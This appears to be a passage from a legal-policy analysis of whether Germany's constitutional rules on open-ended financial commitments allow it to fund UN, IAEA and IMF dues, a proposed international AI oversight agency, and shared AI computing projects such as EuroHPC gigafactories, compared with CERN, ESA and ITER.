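Unpaid dues stay on the account of the member that owes them. At the end of August 2026, the United States owed the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization 156 million dollars plus 102 million euros, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). Germany's assessed dues had fallen since the previous year because its rate dropped from 6.112% to 5.693%, while China's rose from about 15% to 20%.

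When the UN is short of money, it mostly responds by spending less. It can delay a conference or leave a post empty, for example. The United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* (2026) reports that the UN ended 2025 with record arrears of 1.6 billion dollars and started 2026 with strict measures to save cash. The ESM, by contrast, has to pay its creditors on time, so it must turn to its solvent members for the money.

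Other members still bear some of the cost. Under a rule some 75 years old, the UN had to credit unspent money to its members, even if the money was unspent only because others had not paid. If the budget was 100 million dollars, members paid 80 million and the organisation spent 75 million, the old rule produced credits of 25 million, including 20 million that members had never paid. Under the method that the members agreed in June 2026, the UN would return only the 5 million it had in cash.

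The UN's controller expected the change to reduce the credits due over the next twelve months from 1.5 billion dollars to about 320 million. If the UN would have divided the 1.2 billion difference by its regular scale, Germany receives about 68 million less. It may get some of this later, because the UN General Assembly (2026) asked for annual reports on the credits still owed to each state. The UN is trying the new method for four years and will review it before deciding whether to keep it.

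A member that leaves can cost Germany more than one that stays and does not pay. The percentages have to add up to 100, so the remaining members take on the departed member's share. For example, the members of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, account for only 62.491% of the UN scale, so UNIDO multiplies their rates to cover its whole budget. If it raised every rate by the same factor, Germany's 5.692% would become about 9.1%. The risk is current because the United States is withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies. If a member that pays 22% leaves and the budget stays the same, Germany's bill rises by 28%.

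### The IAEA and the IMF

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology, bases its dues on the UN scale. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) proposed collecting about 439 million euros for 2026, counting a dollar as a euro. Because the agency has fewer members than the UN and charges its largest contributor 25%, it multiplies most other members' UN rates by about 0.962. This gives Germany a base rate of 5.48%, or about 24 million euros.

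The real figure is probably a little higher. Inspections account for 172 million euros of the total, and some members pay less than their full rate for them. A group of 32 members, very likely including Germany, makes up the shortfall. Members can therefore pay for others even when nobody defaults, because the scale lowers the rate for some.

The IAEA's budget needs a two-thirds majority, so Germany can be outvoted there too. In practice, the large contributors have kept the budget small. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, published by APLN, an Asia-Pacific nuclear policy network, describes how some governments insisted on low budgets and then paid voluntarily for the programmes they cared about. This protects national treasuries but gives the voluntary donors more influence over what the agency does.

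Unlike ordinary membership dues, an IMF quota is a capital subscription that a country normally pays once, a quarter of it in widely accepted currencies and the rest in its own. Germany's quota in the round that took effect in 2016 was 26.6 billion special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account, worth somewhat more than 30 billion euros. The Bundesbank provides the money, and Germany receives a claim on the IMF for what the fund uses. An increase in quotas requires 85% of the votes, which the other members can reach without Germany, but a member's own quota cannot change without its consent.

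### Five questions drawn from the rulings

The Court has never published a checklist for treaties that cost money. But the points on which the ESM judgments depended can be turned into five questions:

1. Is there a ceiling? The judges let Germany ratify the ESM treaty only once its payments had a secure maximum.
2. Can other members raise the amount against Germany's vote? An increase in the ESM's capital needs Germany's agreement and a German statute.
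3. Do other members' defaults fall on Germany? In the ESM they can, which is why the ceiling had to cover them as well.
4. Can Germany leave? The judges excused the missing exit clause mainly because the ceiling made it unnecessary.
5. Could the sum disable the budget? This is the extreme limit that the judges mentioned but never found exceeded.

| | UN dues | IAEA dues | IMF quota |
|---|---|---|---|
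| Ceiling | None | None | The quota |
| Increase against Germany's vote | Possible, by two-thirds | Possible, by two-thirds | Not possible for Germany's own quota |
| Defaults by others | Smaller credits; a larger share if a member leaves | A larger share if a member leaves | Some loss of interest on Germany's claim |
| Exit | No clause in the Charter | Possible, but that year's dues remain payable | Possible at any time |
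| Threat to the budget | About 470 million dollars a year | At least 24 million euros a year | Over 30 billion euros, in exchange for a claim |

The IMF quota is by far the largest sum in the table and the easiest to defend. The amount is fixed, Germany must agree to any increase, and Germany can leave. The quota resembles the ESM subscription, but without the capital calls that must be paid within seven days. In 2014 the judges counted the IMF among Germany's other risks and saw no problem with the total.

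The UN does worst on the legal questions. It has no ceiling, Germany has no veto, and the Charter does not mention withdrawal. The ESM also lacks an exit clause, but its ceiling makes up for that. States can probably leave the UN, since Indonesia did so in 1965 before returning the following year, but for Germany leaving would be an extreme response to a high bill. If a treaty had to pass every question, Germany's UN membership would be unconstitutional, which nobody on the Court is likely to believe. The answers must therefore count together, and the strongest point in the UN's favour is that the sum is small.

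### Whether a small sum is safe enough

Germany's 470 million dollars is only about 0.1% of the 424 billion euros it planned to spend in 2024, even if a dollar is counted as a euro. In 2022 the judges accepted a worst case of 21.8 billion euros a year for the EU's recovery debt. Germany's regular UN dues would reach that amount only if the UN multiplied its regular budget by about 120, to more than 400 billion dollars.

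The rulings give good reasons to consider the size of a payment. The ban on incalculable burdens applies to burdens that matter for the budget, not to every uncertain expense. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court added that the larger a commitment is, the stronger the Bundestag's rights to approve, refuse and monitor it must be. By that standard, the original act of approval and the yearly budget should be enough for payments of a few hundred million euros.

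German commentators have long disagreed about how to measure a commitment whose cost is uncertain. In 2011 the judges cited Hanno Kube and Rudolf Wendt for the view that Article 115 sets no explicit cap on guarantees. They also cited Helmut Siekmann, who had argued under the older version of the article that guarantees should count as borrowing at least to the extent that experience shows they lead to payments. Siekmann's approach was meant for guarantees, but it also helps with dues. Decades of past bills make next year's UN dues fairly predictable, whereas the ESM had no such record when the Bundestag approved it.

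The objection is that Germany's dues are not legally limited to their current amount. In 2012 the judges thought the ESM treaty probably capped Germany's payments, but they still insisted that the cap be certain, and the Charter has no cap at all. A steep increase would not necessarily deter the majority either, because a state at the minimum rate pays only about 32,000 dollars a year to the regular budget. If dues rose 120-fold, that state would still owe less than 4 million dollars a year, while Germany would owe almost 22 billion.

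The purposes in the UN Charter do not determine how much members must pay either. In 1962, after France and the Soviet Union had refused to pay for some peacekeeping operations, the International Court of Justice advised by nine votes to five that all members may have to share the cost of such operations. Peacekeeping now costs more than the UN's regular budget.

On the reading that worried the judges in 2012, the ESM could have demanded some 240 billion euros from Germany within days, without any new decision by the members. UN dues, by contrast, grow through a series of fixed-term budgets that the members negotiate in public, so the Bundestag can see an increase coming and press the government to resist it. The UN also depends on the countries that pay most of its bills, and if a majority ignored them, they would probably withhold their dues. An enormous increase is therefore very unlikely,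 though the protection against it is political rather than legal.

So UN and IAEA dues probably raise no problem under the rules because they are small, but only other features keep them small. Both organisations assess dues for a limited period, spend them on their own work and do not charge other members for one member's unpaid debts. A treaty could start with equally small dues and have none of these features. If a majority could give an organisation expensive new tasks, or let it borrow heavily and charge the members for its losses, the first year's dues would be a poor guide to the risk. The judges would then have good reason to demand a ceiling at the outset.

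The Bundestag could not set that ceiling by passing a German statute alone. In 1994, the US Congress limited the American share of peacekeeping costs to 25%. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the UN still assesses the United States at 26.15%. On a budget of $5.1 billion, the difference adds about $59 million a year to American debt. By the end of September 2026, American peacekeeping arrears from all causes had reached $2.95 billion. A cap in German law would likewise limit what the government may pay, but not what Germany owes. To limit what it owes, Germany would have to get the ceiling into the treaty before joining, or persuade the other members to amend the treaty afterwards.

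## Compulsory dues for an international AI agency

Two published treaty drafts for an international AI agency would fund it through compulsory dues, and neither sets a maximum in its funding article. If Germany wanted to join such an agency, the Bundestag would need to know whether the dues were more like those of the UN, which probably raise no problem because they are small, or like the ESM's capital calls, which the Court accepted only under a ceiling. The Court has never ruled on a treaty of this kind, so any answer must be inferred from the rescue-fund cases.

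### What the proposals provide

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The draft would ban AI training above a fixed amount of computation and create an International Superintelligence Agency to track AI chips and inspect data centres. All members would meet in a Conference. A 15-member Executive Council, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would approve inspections and recommend the budget.

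A version from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives power to fewer countries. Its Executive Council starts with only the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the draft, was still promoting it in May 2026. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban against non-members, but they would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to enforce it.

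Other proposals take the IAEA as their model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 plan, under which the United States and China would start negotiating at once and the UN would convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency by 2028. An agency that copied the IAEA's financial rules would charge every member dues and could raise them by a two-thirds vote.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and noted that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency. The UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, has since become more ambitious. On 23 November 2026, after a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management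 framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That work would need funding, but Xinhua's report on the Barbados speech, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), does not mention an agency, a budget or dues.

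China has moved faster. Twenty-nine countries founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that by November the organization had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. Neither account mentions money.

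| Proposal | Compulsory payment | Who sets the budget | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by If Anyone Builds It | Yes, for all members | The Conference, with one vote per member | Only on a member's share, it seems; the Executive Council sets it |
| *An International Agreement* | Yes, but only for members of the Executive Council | The Executive Council, by consensus | None in the funding article |
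| An agency with the IAEA's financial rules | Yes, for all members | The members, by two-thirds | None |
| Guterres's call of 23 November | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Shanghai organisation | Not mentioned in either account | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The ceiling in the first draft would not help the Bundestag much. The draft derives its scale of dues from the UN's and lets the Executive Council set a floor and a ceiling for it. The ceiling is most likely a maximum percentage of the budget, like the 22% that the UN charges the United States. A state whose share is capped at 6% would still pay twice as much if the budget doubled. The draft also specifies no special majority for adopting the budget. If a simple majority of those present is enough, then in an agency of 100 states, where the quorum is 51, 26 states could bind the rest.

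The second draft is surprisingly convenient for Germany. As an ordinary member, Germany would contribute nothing to the regular budget, so the Court's rules on financial commitments would hardly matter. If it joined the Executive Council, it would have to pay, but it could block any budget or contribution scale it disliked, which is more protection than it has against the ESM's calls to cover losses. Staying off the Council would have a political drawback, because Germany would be subject to an agency run by the United States and China, and inspectors from those two countries could refuse to let a German company train a large model.

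### How the UN pays for its AI panel

The UN has already created an AI body without charging new dues. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* set up an annual Dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who publish a yearly report on existing research. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources and mandates". It also encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, on condition that these are public.

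Germany therefore helps to fund the panel through its ordinary UN dues, and pays more only if the Assembly enlarges the UN's budget. The amounts are small in any case. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl 2024) reviews the budgets of 20 international organisations and estimates that a body for building scientific consensus on AI would cost about 5 to 50 million dollars a year. Germany's 5.692% share would be about 0.3 to 2.8 million dollars.

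"Existing resources" are shrinking, however. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is about 7% smaller than for 2025, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025), so any staff time for the panel has to come out of other work. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* argues that the panel needs predictable funding to be trusted. More money may be hard to get. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States insisted on a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the experts. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during the session that begins in September 2027. If it then gave the panel a larger budget of its own, Germany would owe its usual share.

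### Thirty million euros a year

Suppose Germany joins an AI agency with an annual budget of 500 million euros and pays 6% of it, or 30 million a year. Curl estimated that an organisation enforcing AI standards would cost 50 to 500 million dollars a year, so this agency is expensive by that standard, though its budget is only slightly larger than the IAEA's. The members adopt the budget by majority, with one vote each, and any member can leave with a year's notice.

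In the agency's second year, the majority doubles the budget over Germany's objection, and Germany now owes 60 million euros. This raises its dues from 0.006% to 0.011% of the 2026 federal budget of about 524.5 billion euros. If the majority kept doubling the agency's budget every year, it would take until the tenth doubling for Germany's bill to pass 21.8 billion euros, the yearly worst case that the judges accepted for the EU's recovery debt. By then the Bundestag would have had many chances to notice and to press for withdrawal.

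The agency fails on the first two of the five questions drawn from the ESM rulings, because its dues have no ceiling and the other members can raise them against Germany's vote. It passes on the remaining three, because one member's arrears do not fall directly on the others, Germany can leave, and the dues are far too small to disable the budget. Germany already belongs to the UN, which is harder to leave and costs far more, so it could presumably join this agency too.

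One argument that an act of approval and a budget line are enough is that the Bundestag would consent both by approving the treaty by statute and by providing the money each year, after seeing what the agency had done with the last instalment. Dues this small probably need no separate vote on each increase. If the agency could give binding orders to companies in Germany, parliament would also need to pass a statute under Article 24, but because of the orders, not the dues.

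The opposing argument is that the agency's work might grow much faster than the IAEA's did. The IAEA's safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but they are now extensive and intrusive, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes with approval. Under the draft treaty by If Anyone Builds It, the agency monitors any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. The agency's head could immediately lower that limit to eight if he or she considered a delay dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of the Executive Council kept it. The agency might then have many more sites to inspect, and members would have to pay for the inspectors even though no parliament had voted on the new limit. The Conference could also revise the treaty's annexes.

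German law already addresses part of this worry. In 2001 the Court held that NATO's members could agree on a new strategic concept without fresh approval from the Bundestag, but that the government may not take part in developing a treaty beyond the programme that parliament approved. An AI agency that extended its inspections to smaller data centres would probably stay within its programme. It would probably exceed the programme if it began to build its own models, unless the treaty had provided for that from the start.

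A new agency's dues are harder to forecast than the UN's because there are no past bills. But even if the agency's spending rose twentyfold, to 10 billion euros a year, Germany would owe 600 million euros a year. A growing mandate alone therefore probably does not make the dues unconstitutional. The argument that they are unconstitutional would be much stronger if the agency could demand money for something other than its own staff and inspections.

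### Levies, compensation and damages

The funding articles of the two drafts don't provide for emergency levies or for compensation to those who have to stop work. Negotiators might well add both, if only to persuade countries with large AI industries to sign. The agency might also owe damages for its own mistakes. The totals in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that the United States and China, which pay 22% and 20% of the dues, have left. If the remaining members cover the gap in proportion to their existing shares, Germany's share rises from 6% to about 10.3% (6/58).

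| Payment | Total in euros | Germany's 6% | Portion of the 2026 federal budget | Germany's bill after both departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dues | 500 million | 30 million | 0.006% | 52 million |
| Dues after doubling | 1 billion | 60 million | 0.011% | 103 million |
| Emergency levy | 10 billion | 600 million | 0.11% | 1.03 billion |
| Damages owed by the agency | 20 billion | 1.2 billion | 0.23% | 2.07 billion |
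| Compensation for halted work | 400 billion | 24 billion | 4.6% | 41.4 billion |

The departures add only 22 million euros to Germany's ordinary dues, and Germany might object more to the politics than to the money. But the departures also raise every other payment Germany owes by the same 72%. A treaty that combines reallocation with open-ended payments is therefore riskier than either feature alone would suggest, because Germany might face the largest claims when the richest members have already left.

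An emergency levy could pay for measures such as buying up chips before they reach a secret data centre. Sixteen H100s cost around 500,000 dollars in 2025, so 10 billion dollars would have bought about 320,000 of them. A levy is a problem mainly because it arrives between budgets and has no upper limit, and less because of its likely size. If the Bundestag approved a treaty that let the agency raise "whatever is necessary", it would give the kind of imprecise authorisation that the judges prohibited in 2011. They would probably accept a levy that could never exceed a fixed limit, for example one year's dues. Without such a limit, Germany's chance of joining lawfully would depend on how far the judges trusted other members not to use the power.

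Compensation is the hardest case. The agency might order a halt to the training of the largest models under a treaty that promises to cover the losses of firms whose data centres stand idle. When Curl wrote in 2024, technology companies were already planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such centres, and nobody could tell the Bundestag at ratification how much they would have spent by the time of a halt. The promise might also increase the bill, since investors who expect compensation have less reason to limit their spending.

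The amount, 24 billion euros, is not obviously too large, since the judges accepted 190 billion for the ESM. The objection is that it would depend on decisions Germany does not control. If the money went to states that had built their own computing centres, the duty to pay might even fall under the 2011 ban on permanent liability for other states' free decisions. The agency's supporters could answer that Germany would be paying for a joint decision to halt, not for anyone's debts. That distinction is fair if Germany can veto the halt. If a majority can order the halt against Germany's vote, the Court would probably insist on a ceiling and, for sums this large, also want the Bundestag to have a say over the payments.

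The agency itself could also cause damage. The draft by If Anyone Builds It entitles the agency's staff to see training code and data and to receive copies of the finished model. A leak might destroy the value of a company's main product. International organisations usually have immunity in national courts, so a company could claim damages mainly where the treaty allowed it.

The members of an international AI agency would not automatically owe its debts. When the International Tin Council, through which governments tried to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued the member states. The British House of Lords rejected the claims in 1989, but the governments still contributed to a settlement of about 180 million pounds. A treaty clause ruling out direct liability would not be enough to protect the German budget, because the agency could put any damages it owed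 into its next budget and collect them as dues. To prevent this, the treaty would have to limit what the agency may charge its members for damages, or require it to insure itself.

### What a ceiling costs

A ceiling would settle most of these doubts, but it might leave the agency short of money in an emergency. Suppose the treaty caps total dues at 500 million euros, the agency spends all of it, and in March it learns of twenty undeclared data centres. It needs another 150 million that year for inspectors and equipment. If the cap is part of the treaty, the members have to amend it and get their parliaments' approval. One country can delay this for years, as Italy has done with the 2021 reform of the ESM. In the draft by If Anyone Builds It, the Executive Council has 24 hours to seek consensus on an urgent technical change before it votes, so it could tighten the rules within a day, but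 the agency could have to wait years for the money to enforce them.

Critics of the IAEA model doubt that any international institution could keep up with AI, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). A tight ceiling on dues would make it even harder for an agency to keep up.

But the cap can be well above the expected cost, because the Court has never required the two to be close. The treaty could cap Germany's payments at 300 million euros a year, ten times the opening dues. The Bundestag would know that the worst case was about 0.06% of the current federal budget, and the agency's budget could grow to 5 billion euros a year before Germany reached the cap. The cap should apply to Germany's payment in euros, not just its percentage share, so that it still holds if other members leave. Even if the United States and China left, the agency could raise almost six times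 its original budget without exceeding Germany's cap.

A reserve would let the agency act faster in a crisis. If every member paid an extra year's dues on joining, Germany would pay 30 million euros once, and the agency could spend 500 million euros without asking anyone. It could refill the reserve from later budgets.

Voluntary contributions above the ceiling are a worse solution. Curl recommends that an AI organisation be able to carry out its core functions even if it loses all voluntary funding, because it will sometimes have to upset its largest donors. If an agency needed a donation from the United States or China to pay for an urgent inspection, it could hardly inspect the country that donated.

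A ceiling on liability would cause the most difficulty for compensation. If the fund were capped at 50 billion euros and Germany's share were 6%, Germany would owe at most 3 billion. The Court would probably accept that if the cap also held after other members left. But if firms claimed 400 billion for their losses, the fund could cover only an eighth of that, and a government that expected its own companies to be among the claimants might refuse to sign.

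## Shared computing projects for AI

An agency that charges Germany 30 million euros a year can double its dues several times before the increase matters to the federal budget. A jointly built computing centre could cost Germany billions from the start, and the Bundestag would have to approve it years before anyone knew the final price. Leaving also offers less protection than it does with an agency, where a state can stop paying for work it no longer wants. A state that quits a half-built data centre may lose what it has already spent.

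Shared projects sometimes lose partners. In 2022, Germany suspended scientific cooperation with Russia, then the second-largest partner in FAIR, a particle accelerator under construction in Darmstadt. As the host, Germany has paid most of the project's extra costs. The Court has not ruled on a project of this kind either.

### Europe's AI gigafactories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers together. It has installed twelve so far. One of them, JUPITER in the German town of Jülich, is among the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU contributes up to 4.12 billion euros to EuroHPC, and the states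 must at least match that contribution. The EU may also add money from its other programmes without counting it towards the maximum.

The regulation also lets EuroHPC support AI gigafactories, which are data centres for training and running very large AI models. In July, EuroHPC JU invited companies to bid for up to seven of them (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) put the cost of each at 4 to 5 billion euros or more. The European Commission's earlier estimate was 3 to 5 billion, according to a question put to the government in the Deutscher Bundestag in March.

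| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at first, in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase, per site | 100 million euros | 200 million euros |
| EU money for the expansion, per site | Up to 400 million euros | Up to 800 million euros |
| Money from participating states | At least as much as the EU pays | At least as much as the EU pays |

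The companies build the gigafactories and pay for construction and running costs, including any overrun. The EU and the states promise to buy computing time from the gigafactories for five years and start paying only when a site is ready to operate.

The EU's contribution is limited to a fixed sum or 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment, whichever is lower. If the equipment for a large site was expected to cost 5 billion euros but ends up costing 8 billion, the percentage limit rises from 850 million to 1.36 billion euros, but the fixed limit still keeps the EU from paying more than 1 billion over both phases.

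Germany has set aside 1 billion euros for AI gigafactories, about 200 million more than it first planned, as *Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf* (2026) reported in August. That would match the EU's maximum funding for one large site. Germany also finances about 24% of the EU budget, so it would indirectly pay up to 1.2 billion of the 5 billion euros that the EU may spend on all seven sites. Only 1 billion of the EU money is firm, and the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

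Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists Germany among 18 states that signed the agreement to buy the computing time jointly. Each state promises to help finance only the gigafactories on its own territory. Germany can be outvoted when EuroHPC chooses the winners, because the decision requires the votes of the EU and of 55% of the member states with 65% of their population, but the other states cannot make Germany match the funding for a site in Spain. If a project has sites in several countries, each operator is liable only for the EU money it receives, whereas the ESM's members may have to cover for one another.

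This arrangement fits the Court's rules well. Public spending is capped, expansion requires new contracts, and Germany is not liable for other states' failures. The arrangement has also given parliaments time to act. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that all states could finish their budget procedures. The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December.

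This much protection leaves the companies with nearly all the risk. EuroHPC expects the public money to attract more than 20 billion euros of private investment, but investors may hesitate while four fifths of the EU's contribution is still uncertain. The model works only for projects with paying customers. If a centre did safety research or gave its results away, the states would have to pay for construction themselves.

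### What a "CERN for AI" might cost

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for such a centre, although people who call for a "CERN for AI" mean different things by it. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen made the comparison in February 2025 when she announced a 20 billion euro fund for gigafactories. Financially the two have little in common, because CERN's member states jointly fund and run the laboratory, while the gigafactories are businesses with public customers. In October 2025 the Commission also presented a plan called RAISE. In questions answered by the Bundesregierung (2025), members of the Greens described it as a virtual European institute that would bring together computing capacity and data for science.

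In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a public laboratory that would develop advanced, trustworthy AI itself. It estimated the cost at 30 to 35 billion euros over the first three years, most of it for computing. That is an average of more than six times CERN's annual spending each year. The price and performance of computing equipment change quickly, so the cost could easily exceed the estimate.

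### Three ways to share the bill

CERN's members finance a common budget in proportion to their national income, and Germany pays about a fifth. Each state has one vote, and two thirds of those voting can adopt the budget. These contributions legally resemble UN dues because the total has no ceiling and Germany can be outvoted.

A review in 2001 found that CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, would cost about 480 million Swiss francs more than planned. CERN cut other research, borrowed 300 million euros from the European Investment Bank and opened the collider years late rather than bill its members for the difference. The members' contributions stayed under control because everyone was willing to wait, which is easier in particle physics than in AI.

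All members of the European Space Agency (ESA) must pay for its general budget and science programme according to national income, and they must agree unanimously on the level of funding for five years at a time. Each member decides whether to join optional programmes, such as rockets or Earth observation, and how much to pay. In November 2025 the members pledged about 22 billion euros, including roughly 5 billion from Germany.

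Under ESA's unusually clear rule on cost overruns, a state has to stay in an optional programme until the costs, adjusted for inflation, exceed the original amount by more than 20%. Then it may leave, and the remaining states decide how to continue. If Germany takes on a quarter of a programme planned at 1 billion euros, it has to accept an increase in its bill from 250 to 300 million, but can leave if the costs rise further. The Bundestag can therefore calculate the worst case before it agrees.

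ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has seven members, including the EU, the United States and China. They deliver most of the reactor as finished parts instead of paying cash. The EU provides about 45% of the construction and the others about 9% each. The agreement gives each part a fixed value, so a member that promised a magnet gets the same credit whether the magnet costs 100 or 200 million euros to make. Germany is not a member and pays through the EU.

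When members contribute parts instead of money, whoever causes an overrun bears its cost, but the members can still face shared costs. ITER found defects in its vessel and cooling pipes and had to lift out a section it had already installed. All the members finance ITER's central staff, who had to be paid throughout the delay. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed a new schedule that added about 5 billion euros to the cost and moved operation with the reactor's intended fuel to 2039.

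| | CERN | ESA's optional programmes | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state promises | A share of the common budget | An amount it chooses | Mostly finished parts |
| Votes | One per state; two thirds adopt the budget | One per participating state | Unanimity on the most important matters, weighted votes on others |
| Overruns | The members share them or the laboratory delays and cuts | Participants share them; above 20% they may leave | The maker of a part bears them; all share the central costs |
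| Leaving | At the end of the year after notice | As above; a state that leaves ESA itself still owes its share of existing commitments | Possible after ten years, except for the EU as host; the full share of construction remains due |

ESA's optional programmes come closest to what the Court has asked for, because the state sets its own contribution and the rules limit how much that contribution can grow. ITER's exit rule protects the remaining members even better. A member that withdraws during construction still owes its share, so its departure should not raise the other members' contributions if it honours the agreement.

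Payment in kind can still expose Germany to open-ended costs in a computing project. If Germany promised to supply 300,000 chips of a certain standard, it would bear the entire risk of a price rise, and the main supplier is a single American company. A promise to supply chips worth 5 billion euros would cap the cost. But the Court would probably be less concerned about an overrun on a building that Germany constructs itself, since no other state would have decided on the extra spending.

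### How 7.5 billion becomes 15 billion

Suppose several states agree to build an AI computing centre for 30 billion euros over six years, with Germany paying a quarter. The costs then rise by 60%, and a partner with a 20% share leaves before paying anything. The treaty requires the remaining states to cover the gap in proportion to their shares.

| | Total cost, in billion euros | Germany's share | Germany's bill, in billion euros |
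|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 30 | 25% | 7.5 |
| After the overrun | 48 | 25% | 12 |
| After the partner leaves | 48 | 31.25% | 15 |

Germany's share rises to 31.25% because it holds 25 of the remaining 80 percentage points. If the partner had left halfway through, after paying 4.8 billion euros, Germany would owe 13.5 billion. Under ITER's exit rule, Germany would still owe 12 billion.

Even 15 billion euros would not overwhelm the German budget. Spread over six years, it comes to 2.5 billion a year, or about 0.5% of the federal budget for 2026, and the judges accepted a possible 21.8 billion a year for the EU's recovery debt. The constitutional difficulty is that the Bundestag approved only 7.5 billion, and other people's decisions would have doubled that amount. If a majority of partners can approve the overrun against Germany's vote, Germany has consented to the other half only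 by signing a treaty that allowed this.

The Bundestag knew the formula when it approved the treaty, and large projects routinely cost more than planned, but parliament could not consider a worst case because Germany's share was a percentage of an unknown sum. For an amount this large, the Court would probably want either a ceiling or a German veto over cost increases.

Now suppose the treaty limits Germany's payments to 8 billion euros unless the Bundestag agrees to more. Germany would reach that limit if the total cost rose to 32 billion, an overrun of less than 7%. The partner's departure alone would also push Germany over the limit, since Germany's share of the original 30 billion would rise to about 9.4 billion. A second vote is therefore almost certain.

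The treaty should require that vote as soon as the forecast exceeds the ceiling, which might be in the second year. If the centre spends 8 billion euros a year instead of the planned 5 billion, and the partner is still paying, Germany contributes 2 billion a year and reaches its ceiling after four years. By then the partners have spent 32 of the 48 billion. The Bundestag can refuse to pay more, but Germany already has 8 billion euros in an unfinished centre, which is the kind of pressure Gauweiler complained about in the rescue cases.

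While the Bundestag deliberates, the project can use a reserve, borrow as CERN did, or let other members advance the money, though the treaty must keep the repayment of any loan under the ceiling too. It can also stop ordering chips. A computing centre can do useful work with two thirds of its chips, so it tolerates a pause better than a particle accelerator, which needs a complete ring. But delay harms a computing centre more in another way, because AI chips become outdated within a few years. If the vote took a year, part of the centre might be obsolete before the rest arrived.

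If the Bundestag refuses, the other participants can pay Germany's missing 4 billion or build a smaller centre. The treaty should specify which they will do and how much computing time Germany keeps. For computing time, it could simply follow the gigafactory rules, which give public funders access in proportion to what they pay.

The best protection is probably to build in stages, with a separate vote on each. The partners could first spend 10 billion euros, of which Germany pays 2.5 billion, and decide on the rest once they know what chips cost. Setting the ceiling for each stage somewhat above the estimate, perhaps by ESA's margin of 20%, would avoid a parliamentary vote over every small overrun.

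### Promising money for later years

A computing project needs funding promises that last much longer than one yearly budget. German law provides for this through commitment authorisations, which allow the government to sign contracts now that oblige it to pay up to a stated amount in later years. The money comes from the budgets of those years.

A small example concerns two of EuroHPC's AI factories, which are smaller predecessors of the gigafactories. As the Bundesregierung's *Vorläufige Haushaltsführung 2025* (2025) records, the finance ministry authorised up to 19.664 million euros in April 2025 for sites in Stuttgart and Jülich:

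- 6.250 million for 2026
- 8.423 million for 2027
- 3.434 million for 2028
- 1.557 million for 2029

The ministry approved this sum outside the budget plan without first informing the Bundestag's budget committee. It argued that EuroHPC had already chosen the sites, that the projects were due to start on 1 April and that a delay would damage Germany's reputation. This reasoning may be acceptable for 20 million euros, but approving 7.5 billion in the same way would break the Court's rule on prior approval.

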